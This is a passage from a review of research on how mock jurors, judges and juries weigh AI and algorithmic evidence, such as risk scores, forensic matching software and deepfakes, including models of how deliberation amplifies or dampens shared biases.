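The researchers excluded everyone who failed an attention check, which left 787 of 1,735 participants in the first experiment and 860 of 1,731 in the second. In *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, Xie (2026) reanalysed the data with everyone included and also found no significant effect.

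A non-significant result can mean that there is no real difference or that the experiment was too imprecise to detect one. Xie therefore used equivalence tests to check whether the data could rule out an effect above a chosen limit of a fifth of a standard deviation. In the first experiment, switching the recommendations changed the average sentence by only 0.04 points on the eight-point scale, and the test ruled out an effect above the limit. In the second, participants leaned towards the AI's recommendation by 0.24 points, and the test narrowly failed to rule out an effect above the limit, so they may have had a small preference for the AI.

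Watamura and colleagues conclude that people defer equally to judges and AI, but the experiments can't show that people deferred to either. Every participant received two opposing recommendations, and nobody decided without advice. People who ignored both recommendations would have produced the same pattern as people who gave them equal weight.

### Wrong advice, before and after

Predicting reoffending is a convenient task for studying whether people repeat an algorithm's mistakes. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that people recruited online, who read short descriptions of defendants, predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. Other researchers then showed lay people an algorithm's predictions to see whether they would use them.

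*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) summarises several of these experiments. In one by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a program's prediction and learned that the program was right 68 per cent of the time. They changed their answers in only a minority of cases. Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that people went along with an algorithm more when it rated black defendants as high risk or white defendants as low risk. Like the reluctance to accept low scores, this suggests that people rely on an algorithm more when it confirms what they already believe.

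Agudo and colleagues suspected that people in experiments like Grgić-Hlača's resisted the machine's advice partly because they had already given their own answer. To test this, they asked people to judge guilt from witness statements that pointed clearly towards guilt or innocence. An invented AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and its rating contradicted the statements in a third of the cases. The researchers didn't mention this error rate. One group saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it before giving their own judgment. The other group gave their judgment first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it.

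The first experiment had 150 participants from Spain, each of whom saw one case in which the AI was wrong. Only 25 endorsed its rating, an over-reliance rate of 17 per cent, but only 58 gave the answer that the witness statements supported. The choices were high, medium and low, so the other 67, or 45 per cent, must have chosen "medium".

When the AI was wrong, 66 per cent of people who answered before seeing its rating judged the case correctly, compared with 37 per cent of those who had already seen it. Once the first group saw the wrong rating and could respond to it, their accuracy fell to 43 per cent.

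In the second experiment, the researchers removed the more ambiguous witness statements, and 260 people judged nine cases each, giving their own estimates of the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the statements suggested innocence, participants who had already seen a wrong AI rating gave an average estimate of 28, compared with 18 for those who had not. When the statements suggested guilt, the averages were 71 and 80. Wrong advice therefore shifted estimates by about ten points even in easy cases, although fewer than a quarter of participants ever endorsed a wrong rating. Seeing correct advice first made no significant difference, though it had improved accuracy in the smaller experiment.

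Agudo and colleagues suggest that the advice acted as an anchor, a starting point that pulls later estimates towards it. Most people moved their estimates partway towards the machine's conclusion rather than adopting it, so few deferred in the strict sense. An over-reliance rate doesn't measure this partial shift. Because a verdict leaves less room for compromise, we can't tell from these results how many verdicts would have changed.

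People may go along with a machine more often at work. Officials in Catalonia use RisCanvi, a program that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Agudo and colleagues report that the officials disagreed with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the prisoners it rated as high risk went on to reoffend. The officials may have accepted a rating because changing it requires a second person's approval, rather than out of deference to the program.

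### The warnings in State v. Loomis

Courts that allow risk scores have sometimes tried to control the scores' influence by telling people about their flaws. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had seen his COMPAS scores. He argued that he couldn't examine the program's method, which its maker treated as a trade secret, and that he had a right to an individual sentence rather than one that relied on group data.

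The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge in 2016 but barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required any report that gives a judge a COMPAS score to include a written warning. The warning must state, among other things, that the maker keeps the program's method secret, that nobody had yet checked its accuracy on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

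Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested these warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021). They recruited 878 Americans with jury experience and showed them fifty past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed people's confidence and their estimates of the risk, but not their bail decisions. People also became no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. Rewriting the warnings in plain language and adding that the program's accuracy was low made little difference.

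Engel and Grgić-Hlača got people to follow the program less only when they combined strong graphic warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers. But the warnings also made people more likely to reject the advice when it was closer to the truth. Like the test-takers in Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, they relied on the advice in the wrong cases.

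## How individual jurors weigh machine-produced forensic evidence

Only one published experiment seems to have tested whether adding a forensic algorithm to an examiner's testimony changes how jurors react. It found no clear difference, but its design made one hard to detect. Researchers know much more about how jurors respond to human examiners. Jurors seem to judge forensic evidence largely by how experienced and certain the witness is, and to pay little attention to whether anyone has tested the method. If they treat software the same way, the person presenting the output could influence them more than the program's accuracy does.

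### A bullet comparison with and without software

In *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, Rogers and Vanderplas (2023) gave 569 American adults a short transcript about an attempted robbery at a convenience store. The only evidence linking the defendant to the crime was a comparison between a bullet from the scene and a gun from his car. Depending on the version, a firearms examiner testified that the gun had fired the bullet, that it had not, or that the comparison was inconclusive. For 259 participants, the examiner also reported the result of a bullet-matching algorithm, and one of its developers explained how it worked and its limits.

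The algorithm is real and compares 3D scans of the scratches that the spiral grooves inside a gun barrel leave on bullets. It reduces each scan to a profile, uses machine learning to score how closely pairs of profiles agree, and averages the scores from the best alignment of the two bullets to produce a number between 0 and 1. In the transcript, this number was 0.989 when the examiner declared a match, 0.34 when the comparison was inconclusive, and 0.034 when the examiner ruled the gun out.

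When the examiner reported a match, 62 per cent of participants voted to convict, compared with 7 per cent after an inconclusive result and 5 per cent after the examiner ruled the gun out. Adding the algorithm hardly changed how likely participants thought it was that Cole's gun had fired the shot or that Cole had committed the crime. Rogers and Vanderplas had worried that people would mistake the match score for a probability, but found no sign that participants' estimates had shifted towards the scores.

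We can't conclude that participants trusted the algorithm as much as the examiner, or at all. Its result always matched the examiner's, so participants who ignored the algorithm would have reached the same verdict as those who deferred to it completely. To measure deference, researchers would need to give some jurors an algorithmic result that contradicts the examiner's, or the algorithmic result alone.

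The ratings also left little room for the algorithm to make a difference, because about 89 per cent of participants rated the examiner's comparison as moderately or extremely reliable, the top two of seven options. Rogers and Vanderplas compare this to an exam with an average mark of 95, which can't separate students who know the material very well from those who have only partly mastered it. Verdicts could vary more, but only 182 people heard that the bullet matched, 75 of them with the algorithm. With groups of that size, conviction rates would have to differ by roughly 15 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

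Hearing about the algorithm may have made people slightly more cautious. Those who heard about it were a little less likely to call firearm evidence in general "extremely reliable", perhaps because they had also heard about the algorithm's limits. Only 25 per cent said they understood everything about the algorithm's method, compared with 38 per cent for the examiner's.

### Fingerprint and DNA figures

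Jurors may notice whether a program's result supports a match but pay little attention to how strongly it does. Rogers and Vanderplas describe a 2018 experiment in which Brandon Garrett, Gregory Mitchell and Nicholas Scurich gave mock jurors fingerprint results from FRStat, the program the US Army's laboratory adopted. The likelihood ratios ranged from 10 to 100,000, but participants' estimates of the chance that the suspect had left the prints did not differ significantly across that range.

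The estimates should have differed greatly. If the other evidence puts the odds that the suspect left the prints at 1 to 1,000, a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the chance to about 1 per cent, and a ratio of 100,000 raises it to about 99 per cent. Even if participants assumed that the laboratory wrongly reports a match in one of every 100 comparisons, the evidence with the largest ratio would still be about eleven times as strong as the evidence with the smallest.

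The way a match figure is expressed can also change how persuasive it is. In an experiment on DNA evidence that Jonathan Koehler published in 2001, people were more likely to believe that the suspect was the source of the DNA when they saw the figure as a probability than as a frequency. Yet only 42 per cent of those who saw the probability could work out how many people in a population of 500,000 would match, compared with 61 per cent of those who saw the frequency.

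If jurors pay little attention to the size of a likelihood ratio, they may not notice when two programs give different estimates of how strong the evidence is. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, describes a federal case in which analysts ran the same DNA evidence through STRmix and TrueAllele, which the Federal Judicial Center identifies as the two most common programs in the United States. Both results favoured the hypothesis that the person had not contributed to the sample, but STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24, while TrueAllele gave ratios from 1.2 million to 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. Thompson argues that such results rest on contestable assumptions and that reports and testimony routinely present them misleadingly. No published mock-juror experiment seems to have tested how jurors react to DNA-interpretation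 software, whether they are given results from one program or two.

In late 2021 Swofford and Champod interviewed three laboratory managers, three prosecutors, three defence lawyers, three judges and three academics. According to Rogers and Vanderplas, some interviewees doubted that jurors would interpret probabilities correctly, and some suggested combining a probability with ordinary "match" language. The FRStat result suggests a problem with this combination, since jurors who already ignore the size of a number would probably rely on the word "match" and ignore the number altogether.

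### Faces, voices and enhanced video

Face recognition has led to wrongful arrests, but there seems to be no completed mock-juror experiment on it. *Artificial Intelligence and Jury Decision Making*, a student project at Texas A&M University–San Antonio, proposes one. Participants would read about a trial in which the main evidence was an eyewitness, a face recognition match or some other physical evidence, and then give a verdict.

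The closest completed research is on people who check a program's suggestions. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a photograph of a person with three candidate faces, none of which belonged to that person. In one task, each candidate came with a similarity score from face recognition software. In another, each came with background information, such as a criminal record. Both the scores and the background information influenced participants' decisions.

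Similar mistakes could reach a jury without anyone mentioning the software. An investigator might see that a program has given one candidate a high score, look at the faces and decide that they match. If the investigator testifies only about that comparison, jurors may treat it as independent human judgment, and they can't consider how far to trust the program because they don't know it was used.

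No mock-juror experiment seems to have tested AI-enhanced video either. University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes a report that calls for special training to help judges and jurors evaluate such footage. It is hard to know what to teach them without knowing whether they trust enhanced video too much, too little or about the right amount.

Jurors may start out sceptical of unfamiliar methods. Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, gave 897 people online written testimony about either fingerprints or a novel voice comparison technique. The odds of a guilty decision were about seven times as high with fingerprints. If 20 per cent of jurors would convict on the voice evidence, for example, about 64 per cent would convict on the fingerprints. The experiment shows that people can be much more wary of a new technique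 than of a familiar one, but it didn't compare software with a human examiner.

Telling jurors that an expert used AI may also make them wary. In *Hypothetical Courtroom*, a student study at the University of Lynchburg, participants read about an expert witness and a defendant with psychopathy. They became significantly less confident in the expert after learning that the expert had used AI. This is weak evidence because participants rated the expert before and after learning this one fact, so they may have guessed that the researcher expected it to matter. This wariness may also fade as jurors become familiar with the tools, whether or not the tools become more accurate.

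Better data may come from PROBabLE Futures, a £3.4 million UK research project that has begun holding mock trials with AI outputs as evidence. A few trials can show what confuses jurors and what they discuss. To measure the effect of the AI outputs, the project would need many juries to hear the same case, some with the outputs and some without.

### What moves jurors when an examiner testifies

Courts have tried to limit the influence of forensic examiners by controlling what they may say. In 2020 Brandon Garrett, Nicholas Scurich and William Crozier published two online experiments on firearm testimony, with about 200 mock jurors for each version of the testimony. They tested wordings that examiners use, government organisations recommend and judges have required. Changing the wording of a match made little difference unless the examiner said only that he could not exclude the gun. CSAFE's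 *Mock Jurors’ Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, a summary from a US research centre for forensic statistics, notes that jurors still place great weight on such testimony, although scientific organisations have questioned it.

The weight jurors give a fingerprint match seems to depend more on how the examiner addresses the possibility of error than on how the examiner phrases the match.

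The most realistic experiments also included deliberation. *Communicating Forensic Science* (Schweitzer, 2016) reports three of them, built around two filmed trials of 35 to 40 minutes. One was a rape case with a bitemark, and the other was an attempted murder case with fingerprints on a mug. Schweitzer's team made 32 versions by changing the forensic expert's testimony. The team first tested written summaries on 904 people online, then showed the films to 876 people in the Phoenix area, some of whom had just been excused from jury duty.

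These people watched in groups of six to eight, recorded their impressions and tried to reach a unanimous verdict. Most groups took 15 to 20 minutes, after which everyone answered questions about the case again. The results for the people who watched the films were:

| What varied | Effect before deliberation | Effect after deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's experience | Strongest influence on the credibility of the evidence, but no direct effect on verdicts | Same pattern |
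| High-tech or low-tech method | Minimal | Same pattern |
| Whether scientists had tested the method | No overall effect | Same pattern |
| Expert's certainty | A certain expert made a guilty verdict over three times as likely | Still the strongest influence |
| Forensic evidence in the defendant's favour | Little | Nearly as strong as the expert's certainty |
| Expert's admission that errors can happen | Weakened the bitemark evidence, somewhat strengthened the fingerprint evidence | Same pattern |

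The minimal effect of high-tech methods is evidence against the fear that jurors are overly impressed by technology. But a human expert vouched for the result in every version, so the finding doesn't establish how jurors would react to software that reaches a conclusion on its own.

Jurors' indifference to scientific testing is more worrying. They found more experienced forensic scientists more credible and paid little attention to whether the method worked, though Schweitzer points out that there is no evidence that these scientists are more accurate. A program's results on cases with known answers are the best guide to how far we should trust it. If jurors ignore those results, they could trust a poor program presented by an experienced witness more than a good program presented by an inexperienced one.

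The effect of admitting error may depend on what jurors already believe. Jurors may have had doubts about bitemarks that the admission confirmed. Most people think fingerprints are reliable, so a fingerprint expert who admitted that errors can happen may simply have seemed honest. Jurors who hear that a face recognition program makes mistakes could react either way, depending on what they already think of face recognition.

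Deliberation made a clear difference in only one of the three experiments. Jurors in that experiment gave little weight to forensic evidence that favoured the defendant before they deliberated, but afterwards it influenced them nearly as much as the expert's certainty did. The experiment had no comparison group of jurors who thought the case over alone, so discussion may not account for the whole change. In the other two experiments, discussion didn't make jurors pay more attention to whether scientists had tested the method. Jurors may be good at reminding each other of an overlooked fact that everyone can understand, but much worse at seeing why a validation study matters.

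A defendant can also call an expert to challenge the prosecution's. In a fingerprint experiment summarised by CSAFE (2025), 38 per cent of mock jurors voted to convict when the defence expert called the comparison inconclusive, and 32 per cent did so when the expert said the print excluded the defendant. Jurors who were especially averse to letting a guilty person go free were less likely to side with the defence expert, except when the expert excluded the defendant. To challenge software this way, the defence must find someone who understands the program and can get access to it.

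### Explanations that satisfy jurors

How an expert explains a result may matter more than the expert's credentials. In *The Message or the Messenger*, Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025) ran three studies with 1,853 mock jurors, who read testimony about touch DNA, the DNA people leave on things they handle. The researchers varied whether the expert had a doctorate or a bachelor's degree. In some of the studies, they also varied the expert's gender, or whether the expert had processed the evidence personally or only supervised the laboratory.

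None of these characteristics consistently influenced verdicts. Jurors who found the explanation more satisfying thought the witness had more expertise, and jurors who thought the witness had more expertise were more likely to reach the verdict the testimony supported.

The first two studies only measured satisfaction, so jurors who already thought the defendant was guilty might have liked an explanation because it pointed to his guilt. The third study varied the confidence, clarity and fluency of the testimony, which makes the case for cause and effect stronger.

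A satisfying explanation can still be wrong. Gittings and colleagues asked about satisfaction partly because people can report it even when they lack the expertise to judge whether an explanation is correct. Jurors could therefore undervalue good software that is hard to explain. *From understanding to justifying* notes that in most forensic fields no statistical model is both explainable and suitable for computing likelihood ratios, and that some fields use deep learning, a form of machine learning whose inner workings are hard to interpret. Researchers can still test such a program on known cases, but jurors may find accurate test results less satisfying than a fingerprint examiner pointing out matching ridges. They may also trust a bad program because the witness explains it clearly and fluently.

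Responsible AI UK reports that several experts who helped PROBabLE Futures prepare its mock trials thought a tool's credibility would depend less on its sophistication than on whether lay people could understand what it did. They also expected jurors to accept some tools more readily than others. For example, jurors can check an AI transcript against the original recording, but they have no similar way to check a tool's search for an object based on a witness's description.

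The discussion also led the project team to warn that lawyers might spend so long arguing about the AI that jurors overlook a weak investigation. Jurors could then be properly sceptical of the software and still reach a bad verdict. These are informed guesses, which the mock trials are meant to test.

### Telling real recordings from fakes

With synthetic media, jurors must first decide whether the evidence is real. Courts already face this problem. In September 2025, a judge in Alameda County, California, dismissed a civil case because of deepfake evidence.

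Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance, and legal training didn't help.

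Participants' accuracy was at chance for images and audio, where they were too ready to accept fakes as genuine. It was below chance for video and text, where they were too ready to dismiss genuine items as fake. In court, the first mistake would let in fabricated evidence, and the second could discredit an honest party's genuine recording.

Scoring below chance suggests that people relied on misleading clues, for example by taking awkward movement or plain prose as a sign of AI. The score also depends on the items tested, since crude fakes would have been easier to spot. The result is therefore stronger evidence that people are bad at this task than that they reliably score below chance.

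Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately. Finishing the task made them less confident, but the drop had little to do with how well each had done. A jury that relied on its most confident member to spot a fake might therefore do no better than one that chose a member at random.

The experiment tests whether participants can detect fake videos, not whether they defer to a program, because they had no program's conclusion to follow. Someone could be bad at spotting fake videos and still weigh a face match score sensibly, or the reverse.

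Both problems arise when a court uses software to detect fakes. Wang and colleagues argue that the proposed federal Rules 707 and 901(c) don't fully address the problem, and they recommend that judges routinely consider technical screening without treating any single tool as decisive. If an expert then told the jury that a detection program had labelled a recording as fake, jurors would again have to decide whether to follow a machine's conclusion.

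## How deliberation can weaken or strengthen a shared tendency

Machine output often shifts individual jurors' opinions only a little, but a small shift in all twelve can change the verdict a great deal or hardly at all, depending largely on how the jurors combine their opinions.

### Two opposed arguments

Suppose a face comparison program has wrongly matched a defendant to a robber. The argument that discussion will protect him has three premises:

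1. At least one juror notices a good reason to doubt the match.
2. That juror mentions the reason and can explain it.
3. The other jurors recognise that the objection is sound and change their minds.

If each of twelve jurors independently has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a problem, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent. Diversity may help too. Gordon's *All Together Now*, a law review article on training jurors, cites studies suggesting that diverse juries debate more thoroughly and examine the facts more closely.

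The most doubtful premise is that other jurors will recognise a sound objection. *Bias in Judgment* (Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer, 1996) describes the psychologist Patrick Laughlin's conditions for one member with the right answer to win over a group. The members must share a way of judging answers, have enough information to find the right one, and be able to recognise it. The member who has it also needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. Simple mathematics problems meet these conditions, but a disputed face match may not, because jurors may disagree about what an error rate implies or may never have been told one.

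Groups can get a probability problem wrong even when it has a clear answer. In a 1990 experiment by Tindale and colleagues, people worked first alone and then in groups of four on problems that tempt people into the conjunction error, which means judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Only 27 per cent of groups avoided the error when one member had avoided it while working alone, and only 42 per cent did when three members had. People apparently found the mistaken answer more convincing than the correct one. Jurors who share a belief that computers are objective could likewise find a mistaken argument about a face match more convincing than a correct one.

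Groups do better on some problems. *Judicial error by groups and individuals* cites a 2007 experiment by Charness and colleagues in which groups of three made significantly fewer errors than individuals when updating probabilities about lotteries. This is encouraging, but people may find it easier to agree on a lottery's odds than on how much to trust a laboratory.

The argument that discussion will make things worse for the defendant also has three premises:

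1. Most jurors favour conviction after hearing the same machine output.
2. The initial majority usually prevails.
3. Jurors treat their agreement as confirmation, although they all relied on the same program.

There is good evidence that the majority on a jury's first vote usually prevails. Waters and Hans, in *A Jury of One*, analysed a survey of jurors from 367 felony trials in four US courts. When a substantial majority, such as eight of twelve, favoured conviction on the first vote, 89 per cent of juries convicted. When a similar majority favoured acquittal, 87 per cent acquitted. The majority may sometimes have had better evidence on its side, so these figures don't prove that the size of a majority alone persuades jurors.

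A jury's verdict can also hide disagreement among its members. In 38 per cent of the juries Waters and Hans studied, at least one juror said they would have reached a different verdict alone. Kerr and colleagues' review found that groups are generally more confident than individuals, though findings are mixed on whether they are overconfident.

The most questionable premise here is that most jurors will start out agreeing with the machine's output. In experiments on individuals, many people ignored such output or moved their own judgments only partway towards it. But the argument can hold without this premise, because a few extra votes can give an evenly divided jury a majority.

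### From twelve opinions to one verdict

A social decision scheme is a rule that gives the probability of each group decision based on the members' opinions before discussion. The psychologist James Davis introduced the idea in 1973. Twelve jurors can split in 13 ways, from unanimous for conviction to unanimous for acquittal, and the scheme gives the chance of conviction for each split.

Let *p* be the chance that any one juror favours conviction before discussion, *k* the number of jurors who do, and *d*(*k*) the chance that a jury with *k* such jurors convicts. If the jurors' opinions are independent, then:

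jury's chance of convicting = sum, for *k* from 0 to 12, of C(12, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ × *d*(*k*)

C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors from twelve. For a jury that follows its initial majority and splits ties evenly, *d*(*k*) is 1 when at least seven jurors favour conviction, 0.5 when six do, and 0 when fewer do.

In a close case, each juror might have a 0.50 chance of favouring conviction, which machine evidence raises to 0.60. Without the machine evidence, the jury's chance of convicting is also 0.50. With it, the chance of an initial majority for conviction is 0.665 and the chance of a tie is 0.177. Half of the ties end in conviction, so the jury's chance of convicting is about 0.75, a rise of about 25 percentage points compared with 10 for each juror.

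In a weak case, the machine evidence might raise each juror's chance of favoring conviction from 0.20 to 0.30. The jury's chance of convicting would rise only from about 0.01 to 0.08, because a majority for conviction would still be rare. The effect would shrink from ten points to about seven, but convictions would become nearly seven times as common, which is worrying if innocent defendants are more likely to face weak cases.

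Larger groups amplify a shared tendency more. A group of three, the size Chiang and colleagues used with COMPAS, would go from 0.50 to only 0.65 in the close case.

Other social decision schemes give very different results. This table applies four of the schemes that Kerr and colleagues discuss to the same two cases:

| Scheme | How the jury decides | Close case | Weak case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | The chance of conviction equals the share of jurors who favour it | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
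| Majority | The larger side wins, and ties split evenly | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Equiprobability | Every verdict with at least one supporter is equally likely | 0.50 to 0.50 | 0.47 to 0.49 |
| Truth wins, if acquittal is "correct" | One juror for acquittal convinces the rest | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 |

The argument that deliberation corrects errors depends on juries behaving as in the last row of the table when a machine is wrong. Kerr and colleagues report that some version of majority rule best describes juries, and that "truth wins" fits problems whose answers are easy to demonstrate.

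The calculation also affects how we should read experiments on individuals. Rogers and Vanderplas could easily have missed a ten-point effect of their bullet-matching algorithm on individual verdicts, but an effect of that size could make a large difference to juries in a close case. They acknowledge that deliberation might have changed their results.

### Comparing juries with jurors

Kerr and colleagues wanted to know whether groups are generally more biased than individuals. They found fewer than 30 studies that had examined both. These covered 15 biases, seven of which had been examined in only one study each. Discussion made bias worse somewhat more often than it reduced it, but neither result predominated. Studies with few groups can also miss a real bias.

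The clearest evidence that deliberation reduces bias came from a 1978 experiment by Kaplan and Miller. Mock jurors saw a re-enacted attempted manslaughter trial in which either the defence lawyer or the prosecutor behaved obnoxiously. Before deliberation, jurors thought the defendant was guiltier when his own lawyer was obnoxious. After ten minutes of discussion in juries of twelve, this difference was no longer significant. Kaplan argued that jurors had concentrated on the legal evidence and so diluted their bias.

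Kerr and colleagues offered another explanation. Majority rule shrinks a bias when the case against the defendant is either strong or weak, as it was in Kaplan and Miller's study, even if jurors don't correct one another. Kerr, Niedermeier and Kaplan (1999) tested this in *Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries* by exposing mock jurors to prejudicial publicity about either a moderate or an extreme case. As expected under majority rule, juries were more biased than individual jurors in the moderate case and less biased in the extreme one.

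This makes majority rule a good first guess for machine evidence, although neither experiment used any. It also means that researchers who test only a very weak or very strong case could wrongly conclude that deliberation eliminates deference.

Jurors can also go wrong by ignoring something they should use, such as a program's error rate. Majority rule can enlarge a small effect on jurors' first opinions, but if hearing the error rate doesn't change those opinions, it can't change verdicts either, as long as juries combine opinions in the same way whether or not they hear it. This fits Schweitzer's finding that scientific testing of a forensic method had no overall effect on jurors before or after they deliberated.

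Discussion can sometimes weaken a tendency that individuals share. In a 1990 study by Wright and colleagues, people had to decide whether someone's behaviour reflected his character or his circumstances. Individuals ignored information about how many others had behaved in the same way, but groups used it properly. So did people who only read a transcript of another group's discussion. The arguments themselves seem to have changed people's minds, since the readers had no majority in the room to follow. A juror who explains why an error rate matters might have the same effect, if the others understand the explanation.

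Kerr and colleagues infer from majority rule that a group is more likely to use information properly if most members already know how. Teaching jurors about false matches before they deliberate may therefore work better than relying on one well-informed juror to persuade the other eleven.

### When jurors' opinions are not independent

The twelve-person calculation treats each juror as a separate draw with the same chance of favouring conviction. Jurors can all hear the same machine evidence without violating this assumption, since *p* already includes its effect. The assumption fails when *p* varies from one jury to another, perhaps because the expert is unusually persuasive in one trial or because a confident juror talks about the forensic match at lunch. Courts have traditionally forbidden jurors to discuss a case before formal deliberation. Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror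 Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation* presents a study by Kerr and Jung (2018), which found that such talk can systematically bias verdicts.

For example, suppose machine evidence raises every juror's chance of favouring conviction by 40 points in one trial in four and has no effect in the others. The average rise is still ten points, but the results for juries change:

| Average juror's chance of favouring conviction | Jury's chance, if *p* is the same in every trial | Jury's chance, if the effect comes from one trial in four |
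|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| Rises from 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.20 |

Correlated trust therefore reduces the effect in the close case and more than doubles the conviction rate in the weak one. If all twelve jurors always thought alike, the jury would behave like a single juror, and a ten-point effect would stay at ten points.

Correlated errors also weaken a common reason for trusting groups. Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem holds that if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than any one juror. Adding more jurors doesn't help if they all believe the same false match. Bottom, Ladha and Miller (2002) point out in *Propagation of Individual Bias through Group Judgment* that recent extensions of the theorem also assume that each person uses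 probability perfectly.

*Evidence of Herding and Stubbornness in Jury Deliberations* (2017) reports significant correlations between jurors' decisions in data from several states. But jurors who vote together may have influenced one another during deliberation, so the correlations don't establish that their opinions were linked beforehand.

### The advantage of arguing for acquittal

In mock criminal juries, jurors who favour acquittal tend to persuade others more often than an equal number who favour conviction. MacCoun and Kerr (1988) combined earlier studies in *Asymmetric influence in mock jury deliberation* and found that this leniency asymmetry was reliable. According to Kerr and colleagues, evenly split juries in that analysis were about four times as likely to acquit as to convict.

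MacCoun and Kerr then ran two experiments with four-person juries that began evenly split. The asymmetry was about as large among members of the public as among students. It appeared when jurors had to be sure of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but not when they only had to decide which side had the stronger evidence. People who listed arguments for both verdicts without group discussion didn't become more lenient, so further thought alone can't explain the effect.

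Real juries show the asymmetry less clearly. Waters and Hans found no sign of it in the felony trials they studied, and they report that *Explaining Jury Verdicts* (Devine, Olafson and colleagues, 2004) did not find it in real juries either. In *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?* (2012), Kerr and MacCoun argued that researchers had coded the data from some field studies in a way that hid the effect. After correcting for this in three studies, they found an asymmetry that was weaker than in mock juries. They suggest that the evidence in real trials is usually more one-sided than in experiments, which leaves less room for the asymmetry.

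The asymmetry should reduce convictions based on machine evidence, but may not reduce the influence of that evidence. Devine, Olafson and colleagues describe a common laboratory pattern in which a two-thirds majority usually wins and juries without one generally acquit or fail to agree. Suppose, to simplify, that a jury convicts if at least eight of its twelve members initially favour conviction, and otherwise acquits. In the close case, machine evidence raises the chance of conviction from 0.19 to 0.44. Both chances are much lower than under simple majority rule, but they still differ by 24 points. In the weak case, the chance of conviction stays below 0.01.

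Incriminating evidence might also weaken the asymmetry. In a 1990 study, Kramer and colleagues showed some mock jurors emotional publicity about a case before the trial. Among the evenly split juries that saw it, six convicted, four acquitted and eight couldn't agree. Among those that saw less emotional publicity, none convicted, two acquitted and nine couldn't agree. These numbers are small, and a computed match is less emotional than a lurid news story. But if a match makes jurors less willing to give the defendant the benefit of the doubt, deliberation could increase the match's influence even among juries that begin with the same split.

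The asymmetry should give machine evidence more influence when it favours the defendant. That may partly explain why forensic evidence in the defendant's favour influenced Schweitzer's jurors much more after deliberation than before.

### Discussion that hardens opinions

Group polarization is the tendency of discussion to push a group's average opinion further in the direction its members already lean. For example, after deliberating, Kaplan and Miller's jurors thought the defendant was guiltier if the case against him was strong, and more likely to be innocent if it was weak.

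Majority rule alone can produce this pattern, because it makes the more popular verdict even more popular. Polarization can also involve jurors changing their minds. A jury that leans towards conviction will probably produce more arguments for conviction, and each juror may hear reasons they hadn't thought of.

Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, found a similar hardening of opinion. They asked the same online juries to judge similar cases more than once, and changed the members' pseudonyms so that they wouldn't realise they had deliberated together before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion hardened the initial majority's opinion. The researchers had expected early exchanges to send a jury in different directions on different occasions. Combining members' opinions without discussion made the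 decisions less consistent.

Hu and colleagues found that juries were only as consistent as individuals. The legal news site JD Supra nevertheless took the study as a reason to trust juries, writing that groups are more likely than individuals to reach consistent and reliable decisions. Consistency also doesn't make a jury accurate, since a jury that believed the same false face match every time would be perfectly consistent.

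If a false match makes most jurors lean slightly towards guilt, polarization should make them more certain of it by the end of deliberation. If most still favour acquittal because of the other evidence, discussion should move them further towards acquittal, even if nobody has found anything wrong with the program. An acquittal would therefore be poor evidence that the jurors had detected the program's mistake.

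### Talking about what everyone already knows

Groups tend to discuss facts all their members know and to overlook facts only one or two know. *Group decision making* describes a study in which groups chose between candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, groups picked the best candidate 83 per cent of the time. When the researchers divided the information so that each member's share made a worse candidate look better, groups rarely picked the best one, even though their members together had the information they needed.

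Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose each juror who remembers a fact has a 10 per cent chance of mentioning it. The chance that someone mentions it is then 72 per cent if all twelve jurors remember it, but 10 per cent if only one does. So although a large jury is likely to include someone who notices a problem, the others may never hear about it.

Jurors all hear the same testimony, so the facts that only some of them know are mostly ones that others forgot or misunderstood, or that a juror learned elsewhere. Everyone is likely to remember that the software reported a match, but perhaps only one juror recalls that the program does worse on blurred images, or knows from her job how often such systems fail. Because groups tend to discuss the facts they share, the match is likely to dominate the conversation unless she speaks up early and the others take her seriously. Jurors are more likely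 to discuss an error rate if the expert states it plainly and the judge repeats it than if it comes up once in cross-examination.

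## What happens when groups discuss risk scores

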